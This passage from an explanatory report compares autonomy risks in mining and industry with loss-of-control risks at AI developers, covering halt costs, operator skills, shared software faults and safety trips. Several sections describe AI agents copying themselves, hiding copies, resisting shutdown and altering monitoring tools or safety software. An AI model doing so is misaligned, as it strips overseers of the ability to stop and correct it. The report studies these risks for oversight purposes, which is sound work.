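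When a study covers only a few cases, a predictor may score well by luck. Four machines can go driverless in 24 different orders, so an irrelevant predictor has about a 4% chance of matching the real order exactly. If researchers try ten unrelated predictors, the chance that at least one matches is about 35%, so they should choose their predictors before they see the results.

Counting individual machines wouldn't solve this. The 420 driverless trucks at Baishihu reflect one owner's decision, so they are much closer to one case than to 420. A study would probably need a couple of hundred separate decisions to tell a fairly good predictor from a mediocre one. The telephone study had an advantage because one company could install the same machine in hundreds of cities.

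Failed trials of autonomy are harder to find than successful ones. Successes can also be reported unevenly. Suppose owners try autonomy on 20 expensive machines and 20 cheap ones, and half of each group succeed. If the trade press reports all ten successes with expensive machines but only five with cheap ones, a researcher who relies on news stories will conclude that expensive machines are twice as likely to go driverless. The sample therefore needs to include abandoned trials and machines that nobody tried to automate. A machine that still has its operator should stay in the data as "not automated by 2026", because dropping it would remove the strongest evidence against any theory that predicted it would be automated early.

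The last danger is that the predictors move together, as high prices, easy driving and restricted access do at mines. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty about each one's separate effect grows as if the sample had shrunk by a factor of:

1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3

A hundred cases would then provide about as much information as 19. Two of the *Atlas*'s measures of government have this problem, with a correlation of 0.96. Garg and colleagues treat them as parts of one cluster and don't try to separate their effects.

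Studying more mines and highway fleets wouldn't help much, because the expensive mining machines work on closed sites while the cheaper highway trucks share the road with others. Researchers would learn more from expensive machines that share their routes, such as airliners and ships, or cheap ones that work on closed sites, such as utility trucks and warehouse robots. They could also follow the same sites for several years, to avoid the problem with Hubbard's comparison of different trucks in a single year.

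## How costly stoppages change the risk, and where it gathers

People can still have control over a machine that works without an operator. Nobody approves each turn that Rio Tinto's driverless trucks take, but anyone driving a vehicle among them can press a button that halts the system. Safety depends on whether people can still stop and replace such a system after relying on it for years, and whether they are willing to bear the cost of stopping it.

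### Accidents, lost skills and strong loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has more than 100 expert contributors and the backing of about 30 governments, treats unreliable AI and loss of control as separate problems. An unreliable system makes mistakes that people can still correct. Loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is much stricter than the definition used so far, which covers any AI system that people can't reliably direct, correct or stop. From here on, "strong loss of control" means the stricter kind.

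An easily overlooked problem between the two is that people may still be able to switch a system off but no longer be able to do its work.

| | Example | Can people stop the system? | Can they do its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | A driverless truck slides on a wet road | Yes | Usually |
| Lost ability to take over | Nobody left at a plant knows how to run it by hand | Yes, but the work stops too | No |
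| Strong loss of control | An AI agent copies itself to outside computers and hides the copies | No, or only at enormous cost | Perhaps |

Researchers call the last case active loss of control, because the AI itself undermines people's efforts to control it. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that they give up control without the software resisting them. A plant that nobody can run by hand is a small example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both kinds as loss of control if people have no clear way to regain it.

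*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", so cost is part of how it defines loss of control. A government could switch off software that ran the national power grid, but this would black out the country if nothing else could run the grid. Stopping a single mine would be far less costly, however expensive its trucks are.

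### Incidents with driverless mine trucks

Official records from Western Australia best show what goes wrong when heavy machines run without operators. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) found that mines reported 53 driverless haul truck incidents to the state's regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered a stretch of road reserved by a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten others, a driverless truck lost its grip on a wet road.

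WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one of the collisions. During a night shift, a controller directed a truck to turn at an intersection that was in the control software but that nobody had marked on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

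These are ordinary failures. The truck followed its instructions, and the mine could have prevented the collision with a few signs. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe no incident in which a truck resisted being stopped or concealed what it was doing.

The records don't include the hours worked, so they don't show whether driverless trucks are safer. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) does include them for one Western Australian mine. Over five financial years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer. The causes also changed, from drivers' lack of awareness to the condition of the roads.

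Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a much bigger improvement, a fall of more than 90% in the overall incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine over the four years in which the driverless trucks arrived. Both figures could be right if incidents became rarer for trucks with and without drivers. In that case, much of the improvement probably came from something other than removing the drivers.

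### The price of a precautionary halt

Suppose an owner suspects a fault in an autonomous system but isn't sure. Halting the system while engineers check it is worth the money if:

chance that the halt prevents an accident × cost of the accident > hours halted × stoppage cost per hour

The table applies this to an eight-hour check and a $20 million accident. The trucks are the hypothetical haul trucks from earlier, at mines where each lost hour costs $400 per truck. The computing cluster's stoppage cost is its capital charge.

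| Site | Stoppage cost per hour | Cost of an eight-hour halt | Smallest chance of an accident that justifies the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry with 4 trucks | $1,600 | $12,800 | 0.064%, or 1 in 1,600 |
| Mine with 40 trucks | $16,000 | $128,000 | 0.64%, or 1 in 160 |
| Cluster of 100,000 accelerators | $170,000 | $1.36 million | 6.8%, or 1 in 15 |

The cluster's owner could ignore a 5% chance of a $20 million accident and still save money on average. The quarry's owner should stop for a chance less than a fiftieth as large. If the owners expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm, the minimum chance that justifies stopping would be five times higher for each of them, or about one in three for the cluster.

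The rule depends on the ratio between the cost of stopping and the cost of an accident, so expensive equipment doesn't always make a halt less likely. An explosion at a refinery costs far more than a collision in a quarry, which may fully offset the refinery's higher cost of stopping. Owners have the strongest reason to keep a system running despite doubts about it where stopping is expensive and other people would suffer most of the harm.

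There is some evidence that managers hesitate to halt production. When the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipelines they shared with it. Their managers were reluctant to stop without approval from shore. But in 2021 the owner of the Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast, shut it for five days after criminals attacked the company's business computers, even though there was no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls.

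Mines have also halted whole fleets as a precaution. In 2018 an autonomous drill struck a parked vehicle, and the mine stopped its other autonomous drills while staff tested their sensors. The next year, a driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction as a storm passed and slid into the path of another, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce a summary of what appears to be the same collision, according to which the mine suspended autonomous operations. But these records begin with an accident, so they can't show how often managers had doubts about a system, left it running and happened to avoid one.

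Frequent false alarms make a halt harder to justify. If only one in 500 ignored warnings would lead to a serious accident, the mine in the table would lose money by stopping for every warning. Its staff would also get used to false alarms.

Restarting can be dangerous too. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two driverless trucks stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed. Staff went out to drive them away. They also deactivated the other vehicles that had lost contact, believing that no truck in the area could restart by itself. But those vehicles were the only thing keeping the two trucks stopped. When staff deactivated the last one, the trucks sounded their horns and drove off as two workers were about to climb aboard. One got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

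Investigators found that staff could override critical safety controls, and that earlier network faults may have made them less alert to danger. They didn't mention any pressure to resume production, so the incident isn't evidence that the cost of idle trucks caused the mistake. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control, and make it obvious in the field when a truck is safe to approach.

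Stopping the AI doesn't always mean stopping the machine. The ENEOS chemical plant and Google's data centres can go back to older automation, so switching off the AI there uses some extra energy but loses little or no output. A driverless truck with no driver nearby has no fallback. If the mine in the table had a fallback that lost only 5% of its output, an eight-hour check would cost $6,400 instead of $128,000, and a chance of about one in 3,000 would justify it.

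### Fewer people who can take over

Manual control works as a fallback only if people still know how to do the job. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found one truck incident that may have resulted from lost driving skill. In 2018 a mine worker manually drove an autonomous truck a short distance and parked it, and it rolled forward into another vehicle. One unclear case is weak evidence, but a clinical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a similar effect in doctors, whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it.

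A shortage of people may be a bigger problem than a lack of skill. At the staffing levels reported for Caterpillar's trucks, a fleet of 40 would need 180 people if humans drove the trucks and about 32 if software did. If the software failed, those 32 could keep only seven trucks running around the clock, even if all of them could drive, and nobody would be left for repairs or the control room.

The owner would need to keep 45 extra drivers to be able to run a quarter of the fleet manually. At the Australian wage used earlier, they would cost $3.9 million a year, or about 30% of what the owner saves by automating. The drivers would also need regular practice, which means taking trucks out of autonomous service. An owner who automated mainly to cut wages is unlikely to pay for this unless a regulator or insurer insists.

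The remaining staff may have little time to spare even on a normal day. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite research in several control rooms, where controllers often worked up to six hours without a break because nobody could relieve them. Fleets had grown faster than mining companies could train new controllers, and some existing controllers left because of the heavy workload.

Requests for help can also arrive all at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, cars blocked the streets, and Waymo suspended its service.

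On the figures given earlier, about ten people on duty could handle the ordinary requests from all 4,000 of Waymo's cars if each request took five minutes. If a quarter of the cars needed help at once, those ten would take more than eight hours to reach the last one. Waymo presumably employs more people than this minimum, but staff kept for a rare emergency are idle most of the time, and their wages are the kind of cost automation is supposed to save.

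### One fault at many sites

A few companies supply most of the world's driverless mine trucks, which means many mines run the same software. Suppose 20 mines each have a 1% chance per year of a software fault that stops all their trucks. If the mines use 20 unrelated systems, one mine will stop about every five years, and all 20 will almost never stop at once. If they share one system and the fault is in the shared part, all 20 will stop together about once a century.

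Each mine's expected loss is the same whether it shares software with the others or not, so no owner has much reason to pay extra for different software. Their customers are worse off with the shared system, though, because they can't buy from another mine while one is closed.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused this kind of failure in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. The software was not an AI controller, but any supplier that updates thousands of machines at once could make the same mistake.

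Mines test new software before they install it. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the testing takes considerable effort, partly because manufacturers tell mines little about what has changed. A small quarry may not have anyone who can do the tests. As autonomy gets cheaper and spreads to smaller sites, more owners will probably depend on the supplier's own checks.

A shared system has advantages too. The supplier learns from faults at every site and can send each repair to all the sites, so each fault may become less likely than it would be with 20 separate systems. Releasing an update at two or three sites first also limits the damage if the update goes wrong.

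AI agents could have a less visible version of the problem, because many products from different companies use the same underlying model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such agents may fail in the same way at the same time, though there is little evidence of this so far in systems people use. This would be a particular problem if a company used one copy of a model to check another's work, since both might miss the same mistake.

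### Independent trips, testing and insurance

Expensive plants have good reasons to spend more on safety, which is the best reply to the worries above. Refineries and chemical plants use independent trips, devices that shut down the equipment when a pressure, temperature or level passes a fixed limit. Each trip has its own sensors and valves, so it should work even if the main controller fails.

Suppose a controller would cause a disaster once a century and the trip fails to respond one time in 100. The trip prevents 99% of the expected loss. At a refinery with $500 million at stake, it saves an average of $4.95 million a year. For a machine worth $5 million, it saves an average of $49,500 a year. If the trip costs $300,000 a year, only the refinery will buy one.

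Engineers also have a way to deal with false alarms at plants that are expensive to stop. They install three sensors and shut the plant down only if at least two of them pass the limit. If each sensor misses a real danger 1% of the time, the group misses it when two or more fail together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If each sensor also gives a false reading 1% of the time, the chance of a false shutdown likewise falls to 0.03%. A high stoppage cost can therefore lead an owner to buy better protection instead of ignoring alarms. The calculation assumes the sensors fail independently, so three sensors with the same defect would be little better than one.

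Trips also need testing. In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and caused an explosion that injured 43 people. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. Nobody at the depot knew that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the right position.

Insurers can refuse to cover a plant until its owner fixes such problems. They have decades of records on fires and explosions to help them set premiums, but much less experience with learned controllers and almost none with general-purpose agents that can access many systems.

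The whole reply is weaker for those agents. A trip works whatever caused the danger because it only compares a measurement with a limit, but no gauge measures whether an agent has left a hidden flaw in a program. An agent with wide permissions might also be able to change the safety software.

### Official advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Their advice covers the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. They warn that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

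The agencies advise owners to limit AI's control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Each AI system should have a fallback to older automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. Operators should keep practising manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate thermometer or the sound of a machine.

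Much of the advice concerns suppliers. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, and some of these need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell owners to demand a list of the AI features in each product, a way to turn them off, and a warning if the supplier discovers the AI can take inappropriate actions. They also prefer that the plant send its data out to the AI, so the AI has no permanent connection into the plant.

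According to CISA, plants typically use predictive models near the equipment and keep language models in their business systems. If owners maintain this division, general-purpose agents will have little direct access to valves and switches. But CISA's advice is voluntary, and owners can save money by ignoring parts of it, because paying someone to approve each action would remove the labour saving and a manual fallback needs trained staff. Yokogawa already sells a control system that supports AI control.

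Mine regulators concentrate on collisions. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five controls that inspectors in New South Wales will check at mines with autonomous equipment. They include keeping people away from the vehicles, collision avoidance, and a reliable way to cut a machine's power. None of the five covers keeping enough people who can drive the trucks, perhaps because a stopped truck endangers nobody. Operators of a power station or water works can't assume that a stoppage is safe, since people need power and water all the time.

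### Heavy industry or AI developers?

Experts who worry most about infrastructure start with the damage a failure could do. A mistake in a power grid could cut off hospitals, phones and water pumps at the same time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control. On that view, a simple controller with no goals could cause a loss of control if enough of society depended on it.

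The case for looking at AI developers and cloud computing instead starts with what the AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets three conditions for active, strong loss of control. The AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is allowed to do.

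A haul truck's controller meets almost none of these conditions. It can steer, brake and follow a route, but it can't write software, rent a computer, deceive its supervisors or copy itself to another machine. It has access to one truck on a closed site, and the truck eventually runs out of fuel. A faulty controller could kill several people, which is a good reason to regulate it, but it would be no better at escaping human control if the truck were ten times as expensive.

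This would change if a general-purpose agent replaced the controller's narrow software. It would also change if an agent were allowed to manage the whole fleet's software, since it could then affect every truck and perhaps the safety systems. In both cases, the danger would come from the agent's abilities and permissions, and the price of the trucks would affect only how much damage it could do.

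At AI developers, the agents that run experiments on costly computing clusters may also have access to the models, the tools that monitor them, and enough computing power to run copies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines hazards inside these companies and lists the loss of human control over their own infrastructure or code as an outcome they would find unacceptable. Its inclusion on that list doesn't show how likely the loss is.

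Some of the relevant abilities have also appeared outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during tests.

Experts disagree about whether strong loss of control will ever happen, and some think it implausible. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems posed no immediate risk of it, partly because agents could not yet work independently for long enough. That reason is now much weaker, because by November the best models could complete some tasks that take people about a week.

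AI developers have some advantages over power companies. They employ many of the people who understand AI systems best, and they can stop a training run and restart it from a saved copy. They might lose a night's computing, whereas stopping a power grid can kill people.

However, the capital charge may understate what a halt would cost a developer. A company that believes it is a few weeks ahead of its competitors may value each day at far more than the roughly $4 million that an idle day costs on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that competitive pressure can lead companies to spend less on safeguards. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a developer has ignored a warning, whereas a mine must report a serious collision to the regulator.

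In October 2025, automation at Amazon's cloud business deleted the internet address of a widely used database service in one of its main regions. The automation couldn't repair the mistake, so engineers restored the address by hand. Websites and apps around the world failed, some of them for much of the day, and Amazon switched off the faulty automation everywhere until it could fix it. This was an ordinary failure of rule-based software, and people regained control within a day. But it shows that a failure at one cloud company can halt many organisations. A general-purpose agent with access to such systems could reach both critical services and spare computers.

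The two sides mostly worry about different kinds of failure. Accidents and lost manual skill are likely to be most serious in infrastructure and heavy industry, where machines can injure people and the public can't wait for the service to return. Strong loss of control is more likely to begin at AI developers or in the cloud, because capable agents already have broad access there. It could then spread to infrastructure through the network connections that CISA wants owners to limit.

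### Signs that the risk is moving

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. If so, changes over several years should reveal more than any single incident. The table lists possible signs of growing risk in each place.

| What to measure | Infrastructure and heavy industry | AI developers and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
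| Permissions | General-purpose agents change control settings or safety limits without approval | Agents change training code, monitoring tools or access rights without approval |
| Ability to take over | Fewer plants pass a drill in which staff run them without AI | More code that no employee has read or could repair |
| Willingness to halt | Longer delays between a warning and a halt, and more overrides of safety controls | Agents keep running while staff investigate suspicious behaviour |
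| Shared faults | More sites install the same supplier's updates on the same day | The same model does the work and checks it |

The most direct signs of strong loss of control are in the AI's own behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking whether systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. The case for concentrating on AI developers would be much weaker if such behaviour appeared in an agent that helped run a power grid. It would be stronger if the behaviour continued to appear only in general-purpose agents at developers and in the cloud, while industrial controllers kept having collisions and network faults.

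Most of these measurements don't exist yet. Western Australia's incident records cover accidents and near misses, but not the warnings managers decided to ignore. Regulators could ask mines and power companies to report each time they override a safety control or delay a stoppage, and could ask AI developers for the same information about their agents. They could then compare how soon each industry stops a system it has reason to doubt.
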